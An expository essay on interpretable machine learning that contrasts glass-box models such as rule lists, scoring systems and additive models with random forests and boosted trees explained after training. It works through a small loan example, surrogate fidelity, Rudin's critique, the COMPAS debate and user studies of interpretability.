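# Transparent models and random forests explained after training: which questions each can answer

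## The models, the explanation methods and a small example

A predictive model is a function, fitted to past cases, that takes the recorded features of a new case and returns a number or a class. A bank, for example, might enter an applicant's income and payment history and get back an estimated chance of default. Some models, including linear models, rule lists, small decision trees and additive models, are short enough to read and are usually called glass-box models. Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, combine many decision trees, often hundreds. People who want to understand an ensemble mostly use a post hoc explanation, a statement about the trained model that a separate procedure produces after training.

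Transparent and black-box models differ by degree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one with a constrained form, where the right constraint depends on the field of use. It allows for a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. For example, a decision tree with five leaves is readable and one with five thousand is not, though both belong to the same model class.

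### Trees and ensembles of trees

Each internal node of a decision tree holds a test on the features, and each leaf holds a prediction. An input starts at the root, goes left or right depending on each test, and ends in exactly one leaf. In a classification tree, the leaf stores an estimated probability for every class, and the tree predicts the most probable one. The tests along the path, joined by "and", form a rule. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) takes that rule as the explanation of the prediction. One of its examples is a tree that predicts the state of a cup of water in a room at temperature T1 with a heater that adds T2. With T1 = −10 and T2 = 20, the input reaches a leaf whose rule is 0 < T1 + T2 < 100, and the tree predicts "liquid".

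Most trees test one feature at a time, so the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box defined by a range for each feature, such as income or age.

Standard algorithms grow trees greedily. They pick the test that best separates the classes in the training data, split the data by it, and repeat the search inside each part. They may cut weak branches afterwards, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that they never correct a bad early split. A deep tree grown this way also tends to fit chance patterns in its sample, so a second sample from the same population can yield quite a different tree.

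Random forests exploit this instability. The recipe in Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, runs as follows:

1. Draw a new training set of the same size from the original one, with replacement. This is a bootstrap sample, and about a third of the original cases are missing from it.
2. Grow a tree on that sample. At each node, pick a small group of features at random and search for the best test among those features only.
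3. Let the tree grow to full size, without pruning.
4. Repeat (Breiman mostly used 100 trees), and let every tree cast one vote on each new case.

A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. On a set of 208 sonar readings with 60 features, the individual trees in Breiman's forest misclassified 31.7% of the cases left out of their samples, while the forest had a test error of 15.9%. Voting helps only to the extent that the trees make different mistakes. Breiman expressed this as a bound: the forest's error on new cases is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s, the strength, is the average lead of the right class over its closest rival in the vote, and ρ is the average correlation between trees. The random choice of features is meant to lower ρ without reducing s much. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose and used it as a guide to design.

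Software does not always follow the original voting rule. According to *Ensembles*, a chapter in the user guide of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, the library's forests average the trees' probabilities instead, which can change the prediction. Suppose three trees give an applicant probabilities of repaying of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Under voting, the forest predicts default because only one of the three trees favours "repay". Under averaging, it predicts repayment because the average is about 0.57. With either rule, the forest computes a score by averaging or counting, then reaches a decision by comparing the score with a threshold, here one half. The distinction between score and decision matters for almost every question about the forest.

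Boosting also combines decision trees, but it grows them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones (more exactly, to the negative gradient of the loss). It usually multiplies each tree's contribution by a constant, the learning rate, often 0.1 or less. The trees are shallow and too crude to use alone, unlike the deep, overfitted trees that a forest averages. For a yes/no outcome, the sum is a score in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−score) converts it to a probability p. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) describes a loan model with three boosted trees. For one applicant, the trees output 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, which sum to 2.27, giving a probability of about 0.91.

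In a sum of trees of depth h, each interaction can involve at most h features. Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. If each boosted tree has only one split, the model's score therefore contains no interactions.

A reader can understand any single tree in an ensemble, but there are too many trees to follow together. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) fitted a small tree to survey data on household income, and four sentences describe it completely. A boosted ensemble fitted to the same data has 500 trees of depth six, each with 64 leaves. Describing it takes 32,000 such sentences, one for each leaf, and every prediction uses 500 of them, one from each tree. Breiman, whom Liu and colleagues quote, gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

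### Models built for reading

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and treats the total as log-odds. A coefficient of 0.7 means that one more unit of the feature multiplies the odds by e^0.7, roughly two, whatever values the other features have.

A point-scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number coefficients, so a person can calculate the score without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for sleep apnea. It adds 4 points for age 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and another 2 for an index of at least 40, and it subtracts 6 for being female. A patient with a total above 1 is referred for testing. A woman of 65 with hypertension and an index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she is referred. Without hypertension she would score −2 and would not be referred.

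A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements, and the first statement whose condition holds determines the prediction. Every rule list is a tree that branches to one side only, and writing one rule per leaf turns any tree into a rule list.

Additive models loosen the linear form. The score is

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where each f is a function of one feature and may bend or jump as the data require. A reader can plot each function as a curve and see, for instance, how the score for diabetes risk changes with blood glucose. Some additive models include a few functions of two features, which a heat map can display. The literature also calls these models generalized additive models, or GAMs. One common variety, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), learns its component functions with boosted trees and stores them as lookup tables. If every curve is a straight line, the additive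 model is simply a linear one.

### Explanations made after training

A post hoc explanation can be local, covering one prediction such as the refusal of one applicant, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. Some techniques can provide both, such as fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates another model's predictions. An analyst can fit the surrogate over the whole range of inputs or only near one applicant. The usual measure of its quality is fidelity, the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the original model agree.

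Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-agnostic method only submits inputs and records outputs. The textbook section *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* says that such a method has no access to weights or structure. It works on any model, including one on somebody else's server. A model-specific method uses the model's internal structure, and *Transparent AI* (2025) describes such methods as generally more precise. In practice, the two categories overlap slightly. State and colleagues have a tool for exact reasoning about decision trees, which they apply to other models through a surrogate tree. They call the result model-agnostic only if the surrogate's fidelity is high enough.

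Access to a forest's structure matters a good deal, because that structure is a complete and finite description of the model. If we choose one leaf from every tree, the inputs that reach all of those leaves form a box, possibly empty, on which the score is constant. The three trees in the loan model of Zhao and colleagues have three, four and two leaves, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. For 500 trees of 64 leaves each, the number of combinations has more than 900 digits, although most of them are contradictory and so give empty boxes. A bank that owns a forest therefore has a complete description of it, which no one can read through but a program can search. A refused applicant or an outside auditor may only be able to send queries.

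### A forest for three facts about a borrower

A forest small enough to check by hand decides whether to approve a loan from three yes/no features of the applicant: high income, clean record (no past default) and long employment. It has three trees, each with a single split on a different feature, and each tree votes to approve if its feature is a "yes". The score is the share of votes to approve, and two votes are enough for approval. Applicant A has a high income and a clean record but a short employment history, written (1,1,0). Applicant B has a high income and a long employment history but a past default, written (1,0,1). Both score 2/3, so both get the loan.

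The following rule list makes the same decisions:

1. If high income and clean record, approve.
2. Otherwise, if high income and long employment, approve.
3. Otherwise, if clean record and long employment, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

There are only eight possible applicants, so a table can show the agreement in full.

| High income | Clean record | Long employment | Forest score | Rule that applies | Decision |
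|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (applicant A) | 2/3 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (applicant B) | 2/3 | 2 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 4 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 4 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 4 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | refuse |

The two forms agree on every decision, but the rule list omits the score. Rule 1 covers both applicant A, who scores 2/3, and the applicant with three yeses, who scores 1. A point-scoring system with one point per "yes" and a threshold of two would preserve both the decisions and the scores. A model's function is therefore distinct from the form in which it is written, and a tiny forest can be perfectly transparent. Real forests do not simplify this way. Thirty yes/no features already allow more than a billion different applicants, and nothing guarantees that a short rule list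 will match a forest on all of them.

People ask several different things when they ask for an explanation of a model like this one:

- How does the model work? Here, it approves anyone with at least two yeses.
- What does it rely on overall? The three features have equal weight in the vote, though how much each one matters across a real population also depends on who applies.
- Why did this applicant get this score? An answer divides A's 2/3 among the features. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could reveal the features, are a popular way to do it.
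- Which facts were enough for the decision? A's income and clean record settle the matter whatever the employment history, which makes them a sufficient reason.
- What would reverse the decision? For A, the loss of either the high income or the clean record.
- What can the model never do? It can never turn an approval into a refusal because a "no" became a "yes". A proof that such a property holds for every possible input is a certificate.

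Some of these questions concern the score and others the decision, and an answer to one can be useless for another. For example, A's short employment history did not contribute to the approval, but a longer one would have raised the score to 1.

### Questions about the world

The answers to all six questions depend on the model and, in some cases, on a stated population. None of them is about whether long employment makes people repay their debts. If A stays in the job for another five years, the forest's score will certainly rise, but A's actual chance of repaying may not. The forest could be wrong about borrowers, or right only because steady jobs tend to go together with something else that affects repayment. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

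In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call the two projects model audit and scientific inference. An auditor is sceptical at first and checks the model against known facts or against legal and ethical norms. The auditor may even be interested in how the model behaves on absurd combinations of features. A scientist wants to learn from the model but has to trust it first, so auditing comes before inference. Freiesleben and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, a model trained in the ordinary way supports conclusions only about association, not cause.

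Readable models have the same limit. In the running example, a researcher predicts pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades with the line 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is the pupil's Portuguese grade minus the average. A reader can see how this model works. But to conclude that language and mathematical skill go together among pupils, the researcher also needs the model to predict well and its statistical assumptions to hold. Even then, the 0.77 does not show that better Portuguese lessons would raise mathematics grades.

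The right explanation method can depend on the application. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a bank with a cancer laboratory. An applicant refused by the bank needs to know what the bank's model responds to. Giving credit to a feature the model ignores would mislead the applicant, even if that feature is closely correlated with features the model uses. The laboratory is looking for genes that influence the response to a drug. A sparse linear model may keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, but the dropped genes are also worth testing, so an explanation that gives them some credit would help the laboratory's biologists.

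## What a person can read off a transparent model

In principle, a glass-box model needs no second procedure to explain it. What a person learns from reading one depends on the model's size, what its features mean and how well the person understands the display.

### Meanings of "transparent"

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three properties that people call "transparent". The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can work through every step from a case and the model's parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. The point score for sleep apnea is simulatable, since it takes only a few additions. Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that someone can put in plain words, as when a tree node stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns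 the training procedure. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet.

A model can have one of these properties without another. If a bank fits a linear model to three features labelled only V1, V2 and V3, people outside the bank can calculate its score without knowing what the features measure. "Reasonable time" is a vague standard, but only within a few orders of magnitude, because human capacity is so limited. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

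Rudin defines interpretable models by constraints on their form. These constraints can come from expert knowledge, for instance that a risk must rise with a certain feature. For ordinary tables of data, she most often favours sparsity, meaning few features, rules or terms. Her main argument, from psychology, is that people can handle about seven things at once, plus or minus two, so they can see how the features work jointly only in a sparse model.

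Rudin also makes practical arguments, using the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain an error, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs. A short model also makes omissions easier to see. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to consider it themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know that it is left out.

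### Readable kinds of model at unreadable sizes

A linear model with 300 features is no longer simulatable. Each coefficient still has a definition, but it is long in plain words. It is the difference in the prediction between people who differ by one unit in that feature and are alike in the other 299. The choice of those other features can reverse the coefficient's sign. In Lipton's example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Correlation among the features makes the coefficients harder still to interpret, because the fit can shift weight from one feature to another.

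Long rule lists have a different weakness. Each rule is in plain words, but a reader can't tell from the rule alone whom it affects. In the small loan example, the second rule is "high income and long employment", but it applies only to applicants with a past default, because the first rule covers everyone else. In a list of 3,000 rules, rule 2,000 applies only to cases that matched none of the 1,999 rules above it.

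A large decision tree can still be readable one case at a time. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A balanced tree with 4,096 leaves is far too big to read in full, but it classifies any case in 12 tests. A person can read those 12, though the decision may not need all of them.

The same is true of an explainable boosting machine, whose size is the size of its tables. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes a training algorithm that cycles repeatedly through the features, fitting a shallow tree on one feature at a time to the remaining errors. The algorithm also detects useful pairs of features and adds functions for them, then averages the functions from several models trained on different subsamples. When tuning their models, Liyanage and Thayasivam let the maximum number of bins (value ranges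 that share one table entry) range from 64 to 512 per feature, and the number of pairs from zero to ten.

An EBM with 20 features of 256 bins each and ten pairs with 32-by-32 tables contains 5,120 + 10,240 = 15,360 numbers. One applicant's score is the sum of a constant and 30 of these numbers, which is tedious to add up but not difficult. To survey the whole model, a reader looks at 20 curves and ten heat maps. The reader can take in a steadily rising curve as a single fact, however many numbers it takes to store, but not a curve with forty jumps. How readable an EBM is therefore depends partly on the shapes it learns from the data, which nobody knows before training.

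### Shallow ensembles as additive models

Anyone can rewrite a forest of 500 one-split trees as a readable additive model. One-split trees produce no interactions, so adding them up feature by feature gives one function for each feature. Suppose three trees test income. One adds 0.2 to the score for incomes of $20,000 or more, another adds 0.3 at $35,000 or more, and the third subtracts 0.1 at $80,000 or more. Together they contribute 0, then 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.4 as income rises. The reader can replace the three trees with this step curve. If the 500 trees use ten features, ten curves can replace them without changing any applicant's score.

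*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to deeper trees. At depth two, each leaf involves one feature or a pair. The paper's algorithm first collects all leaves that involve the same features into one curve or table. A pair of features with 50 split points each needs a table of 51 × 51 = 2,601 cells.

Different curves and tables can still give the same predictions. For example, adding 0.1 to the income curve wherever income is high and subtracting 0.1 from the matching cells of an income-and-record table leaves every prediction unchanged. The algorithm therefore "purifies" the tables. It subtracts the average of each row and column from the table, adds those averages to the single-feature curves, and repeats this until the averages left in the table are practically zero. Yang and colleagues start with plain averages, and for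 real data they describe a version that weights each cell by the number of cases in it.

The choice of weights affects what the reader sees. For example, suppose a model gives a score of 1 to applicants with both a high income and a clean record, and 0 to everyone else. The table below splits each score into a constant, an income effect, a record effect and a pair effect, in that order, for two populations in which the two features are independent.

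| High income | Clean record | Score | Half of applicants have each feature | 90% of applicants have each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 | 0.81 + 0.09 − 0.81 − 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 | 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.09 − 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.81 − 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.81 |

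The model is the same in both columns, but the income curve rises by 0.5 from low to high income in the first population and by 0.9 in the second, where nearly everyone has a clean record and income alone determines the outcome in most cases. Both decompositions are exact. A reader who sees only the curve needs to know which population the analyst used.

The number of terms also affects how much a person can read. With p features, a depth-two ensemble can have up to p(p + 1)/2 terms, which for 20 features means 20 curves and 190 heat maps. Depth three adds three-way terms, which Yang and colleagues plot in slices. They stop there because the tables for four or more features become too large to purify in practice. With 50 split points per feature, a three-way table has about 133,000 cells and a four-way table about 6.8 million.

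I think the argument succeeds as far as the form of the model goes.

A depth-two boosted ensemble and an EBM with pairs have the same kind of formula and differ only in how they are trained. The EBM fits the single-feature functions first and the pairs afterwards, while ordinary boosting picks whichever split helps most and can spread small effects over many pairs. Because the trees all merge into the same tables, the number of terms matters much more to the reader than the number of trees. Yang and colleagues therefore also suggest deleting weak terms after the conversion. This changes the model slightly, so the shorter description is exact only if the owner uses the pruned model. These steps don't make a forest grown by Breiman's recipe readable, because its full-sized trees can test a dozen features on a single path.

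### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for reading a model comes from an additive model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It estimated the probability that patients with pneumonia would die, and it gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. According to Lipton, this was probably because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment, which saved lives. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, these patients might lose the treatment that had lowered their estimated risk.

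The pattern was easy to find because the additive model has a separate term for asthma, and anyone who looks at the term can see its sign. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The test patients come from the same records and had the same treatment, so the low predicted risk for asthma is correct for them. With a tree ensemble, an analyst could switch the asthma entry on and off for some patients and see that the predicted risk is lower with asthma. But the analyst would have to think of checking asthma first, and the result would hold only for the patients tried.

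Reading the model did not explain the pattern, though. The asthma term could be negative because asthma protects people, because clerks recorded it badly, or because doctors took more care with asthmatic patients. Choosing between these explanations takes someone who knows how hospitals treat pneumonia. Correcting the model also takes medical judgement. An analyst can easily set the asthma term to zero, but zero may be wrong too, and other features correlated with asthma may carry part of the same pattern.

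### Predicting what the model will do

In the pneumonia case, experts were looking for problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what transparency does for laypeople, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Every group received the same predictions, and only the display varied. Participants saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, with or without its coefficients.

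In the first experiment, about 250 of the 1,250 participants had no model. The others studied ten apartments with the model's predictions and the true prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. Participants who could see a model's two coefficients guessed its predictions best, while those who could see eight did worse than those who saw none. A repeat with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

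Eight features fall within Rudin's limit of seven plus or minus two. But each feature has a value, a coefficient and a product, so a reader calculating the prediction has to keep track of far more than eight things. Counting features may be too lenient a way to apply the limit.

The better form also depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted the output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some studied a decision tree of depth two or three, some a set of linear weights, and some both in turn. Each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown. On mushrooms, with the explanation in view, people with the tree were right 78.7% of the time and people with the weights 65.6%. On wine, with the explanation hidden, people who had studied the weights were right 72.3% of the time and people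 who had studied the tree 63.9%. Readers of the tree did much worse on both datasets once it was hidden, while readers of the weights did about as well from memory.

Participants also had to change one attribute so that the network's answer would flip, which was harder. On wine, 43.6% of attempts succeeded with weights and 26.8% with trees, and on mushrooms the forms did not differ significantly. The task may have been difficult partly because the thresholds in the explanation did not exactly match the network's. People reading the deciding model itself would not have that problem, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested both forms only as surrogates.

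Decision tables may suit readers better than trees or rules. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) reports that when Huysmans and colleagues compared such formats in 2011, decision tables came out best on accuracy, speed, confidence and ease of use.

### Catching the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their test with two unusual apartments. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who could not.

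The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In a fourth, with 800 people, half were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again did worse, but with it there was no significant difference between the two displays. These results are consistent with information overload, though the experiments did not measure attention directly.

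Transparency did not make people rely on the model more sensibly in ordinary cases either. Participants followed the transparent two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. They estimated prices better with a model than without one, but would have done better still by copying its predictions.

The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see the large coefficient. Seeing it helped them search the model for weak points, much as happened with the pneumonia model, but it hindered the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another. The experiments used only laypeople, one kind of model and one task, and the "black box" was the same linear model with its coefficients hidden. We therefore can't draw conclusions from them about a forest with a post hoc explanation.

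### Additive models against explained ensembles

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) came closer to that comparison, with data scientists as readers. One group used an additive model and its own plots. The other used boosted trees from the widely used program LightGBM, with plots from SHAP, a package that computes Shapley values. Both models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and their accuracy was nearly equal.

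The researchers first watched 11 data scientists work, six with the additive model and five with SHAP. They had planted flaws in the data. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as someone might when filling in missing values carelessly, and the predictions jumped at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this, and only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six issues, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a find. They rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the additive model saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

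In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, those using the additive model answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than those using SHAP, felt surer that they understood the plots, and reported less mental effort. Some participants in each group received doctored plots that swapped the names of the most and least important features. These participants had less confidence in the model, and those using the additive model ended up more sceptical than those using SHAP. But few people in any group said they suspected a problem with the data, the model or the tool, and only 18.3% rated the model's readiness as low.

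Across both tools, only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on the plot of a single feature, and nearly half did not understand it at all. An additive curve shows part of the model exactly, but a reader who mistakes its log-odds for people's actual incomes will still draw false conclusions. Participants who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model.

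The additive model's advantage is the most direct evidence here that a glass-box model can be easier to read than an explained ensemble. The source of the advantage is unclear because the models, explanation methods and drawings all differed. Several participants complained about SHAP's unexplained values and mismatched scales, which a better design might fix. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, where the EBM was developed, though they registered their main comparisons in advance.

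Other results are mixed. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which introduces a neural-network version of additive models, cites a clinical study by Hegselmann and colleagues that found that doctors could interpret additive models. It also cites work by Tan and colleagues in which users discovered more patterns with an additive model than with a decision tree. However, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Bell and colleagues studied real policy problems and found interpretable models, as a class, no more explainable than black boxes.

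*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions rather than comprehension, using 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw a risk score from either logistic regression or LightGBM, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and a few written reasons, and judged whether the case was risky. The researchers tried eight versions of the Shapley calculation. None reliably made the reviewers more accurate than the score alone, but several made them more confident. With one version, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation. Accuracy depended far more on the model than on the explanation, and it fell steeply as the error in the score grew.

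That experiment included both a readable model and an ensemble but did not test one against the other. The analysis pooled the two and treated model type as a background variable. Reviewers saw the same kind of Shapley chart for logistic regression as for LightGBM, and never saw the regression's coefficients. A proper test would give one group the additive model itself and another group an ensemble with its explanation, keep the charts as similar as possible, and score both groups on errors caught and correct decisions.

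## When a description of a forest is true of the forest

An additive model calculates its predictions directly from its curves. People usually explain a random forest with a separate description, such as a short tree, a few rules or a list of weights, so readers need to know whether that description is also true of the forest.

### Agreement, shared features and partial truths

The usual measure is fidelity, the probability that a surrogate and the forest agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. When the output is a number, analysts instead report the average size of the difference between their outputs.

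The small loan forest approves anyone with at least two of three features: high income, clean record and long employment. A surrogate for it might be "approve if income is high". This rule agrees with the forest on six of the eight possible applicants, so its fidelity is 75% if all eight are equally common. It wrongly predicts approval for an applicant with only a high income, and refusal for one with a low income, a clean record and long employment.

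The same rule's fidelity rises to 91% in a population where 90% of applicants have each feature, independently of the others, because the two exceptions then make up 0.9% and 8.1% of applicants. But among low-income applicants in that population, the rule matches the forest only 19% of the time. A bank that quotes 91% to a low-income applicant is giving a figure that is true of the whole population but hardly applies to that applicant.

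A surrogate can agree perfectly with the forest and still use different features. Suppose the bank also records home ownership, and in its files everyone with a high income owns a home and nobody else does. A surrogate that approves anyone with at least two of "owns a home", "clean record" and "long employment" matches the forest on every applicant in the files. Applicant A has a high income, a clean record and a short employment history, and would conclude from the surrogate that selling the house would mean losing the loan. The forest does not use home ownership, so the sale would not change its decision.

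A statement can also be true of the forest without reproducing its decision for every applicant. "The forest approves everyone with a high income and a clean record" is correct for the two of the eight possible applicants it covers, and makes no prediction about the other six.

### Why Rudin thinks explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Her argument has five steps, the third of which she leaves implicit:

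1. An explanation is a second model meant to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box.
3. The black box is too complicated to understand, so no readable model matches it everywhere.
4. The explanation therefore disagrees with the black box on some inputs.
5. People who cannot tell whether their explanation is correct cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the black box either.

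Rudin illustrates the last step with an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and is wrong the other 10%.

The bank can partly answer this by running both models on the applicant and withholding the explanation if they disagree. But the explanation can give the wrong reason even when the models agree on the decision. Applicant B has a high income, long employment and a past default. The forest and the rule "approve if income is high" both approve B, but B's income alone is not enough for the forest. Without the long employment, the forest would refuse B, while the rule would still predict approval.

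The inference from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box is weaker. A forest may perform well on test cases even if its surrogate is bad. The owner only loses one way to find faults that the test cases don't reveal.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

A more important misconception, according to Rudin, is that a surrogate with good fidelity must work like the original. Her example is again COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with race among the inputs. It treated the regression as a description of COMPAS and concluded that being African-American led to a higher score even after controlling for criminal history and sex. Rudin points out that most such tools use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race, a surrogate can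 predict the scores well from race even if the tool never receives it.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover how COMPAS uses age. According to the tool's documentation, its raw score is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and several questionnaire-based subscales. Only the two age terms can lower the score, so the lowest scores at each age should belong to people whose first arrest is the current one and whose answers are the least risky. If the documentation is right, these scores should fall at a constant rate with age. Instead, they fall by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that.

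The bend matters because ProPublica's regression allowed only a straight line for age. A straight line fitted to such a curve is too low for the youngest defendants and too high for those in middle age. If one racial group has more very young defendants, a higher score for that group can reduce the regression's errors, and the race coefficient then makes up for the badly fitted age term.

This reconstruction is also a guess about a hidden model. It assumes that the score is additive, that no subscale lowers it, and that at most ages somebody in the data has the lowest value on every subscale. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items behind two of the subscales, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. They conclude that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, which is a weaker claim than that it doesn't. Their result also doesn't rule out other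 sources of unequal treatment. For example, the questionnaire includes a question about how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, and a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by the definition ProPublica chose.

If the conjecture is right, COMPAS is itself an additive model, and it is opaque because it is secret, not because of its form. The owner of a forest could quickly answer the equivalent question, whether the forest uses race directly, by listing every feature that its trees test.

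### Exact answers to narrow questions

"No tree in this forest tests race" is an exact statement about a forest that nobody can read through. So is "the forest approves everyone with a high income and a clean record". Neither statement imitates the forest, so the first step of Rudin's argument does not apply to them. Her argument works against surrogates that make a prediction for every input, but it doesn't follow that every answer to a question about a black box is wrong.

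Rudin comes close to accepting this. She says many so-called explanations are useful summaries of a model's predictions, and proposes calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Either name would suit the loan surrogate with 75% fidelity, but the statement about race is more than a summary because it is a fact about how the forest calculates.

Narrow answers have a different weakness in that they may be true but useless. For example, repeating the forest's decision to the applicant is accurate but doesn't explain the reasons for it.

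### A forest rewritten as one tree

Rudin's second step considers an explanation that matches the model everywhere. Such explanations exist for forests. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest single tree that makes the same decision as a forest on every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. They measure size by depth or number of leaves.

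Their algorithm first collects every threshold that the forest uses. These thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes, called cells, and the forest makes the same decision everywhere inside a cell. With h₁ thresholds on the first feature, h₂ on the second and so on, there are (h₁ + 1)(h₂ + 1)…(hₚ + 1) cells.

The algorithm then works on regions, which are larger boxes made of neighbouring cells. If the forest makes the same decision throughout a region, one leaf is enough and the depth is 0. Otherwise, the smallest depth is

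1 + max(depth of left part, depth of right part),

minimised over every way of splitting the region at one of the thresholds. The algorithm stores the answer for each region, because the same region comes up again and again. It also saves work by using the fact that a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region containing it.

For the loan forest, the result is a tree with six leaves. It tests income first, then the record. If income is high and the record is clean, it approves. If income is low and there is a past default, it refuses. In the other cases, the decision depends on employment. Like the rule list for the same forest, this tree omits the scores, which would take all eight leaves to show.

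The problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the forest. Even checking whether a proposed tree matches the forest everywhere is NP-hard. In practice, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features and much more slowly with the number of trees.

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten forests per dataset.

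| Dataset | All ten trees together | Exact tree of least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO credit data | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Pulsar candidates | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |

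On three of the six datasets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves is smaller than the forest it replaces. For the breast-cancer forests, an exact tree needs at least 890 leaves on average, so an exact description of them is too long to read.

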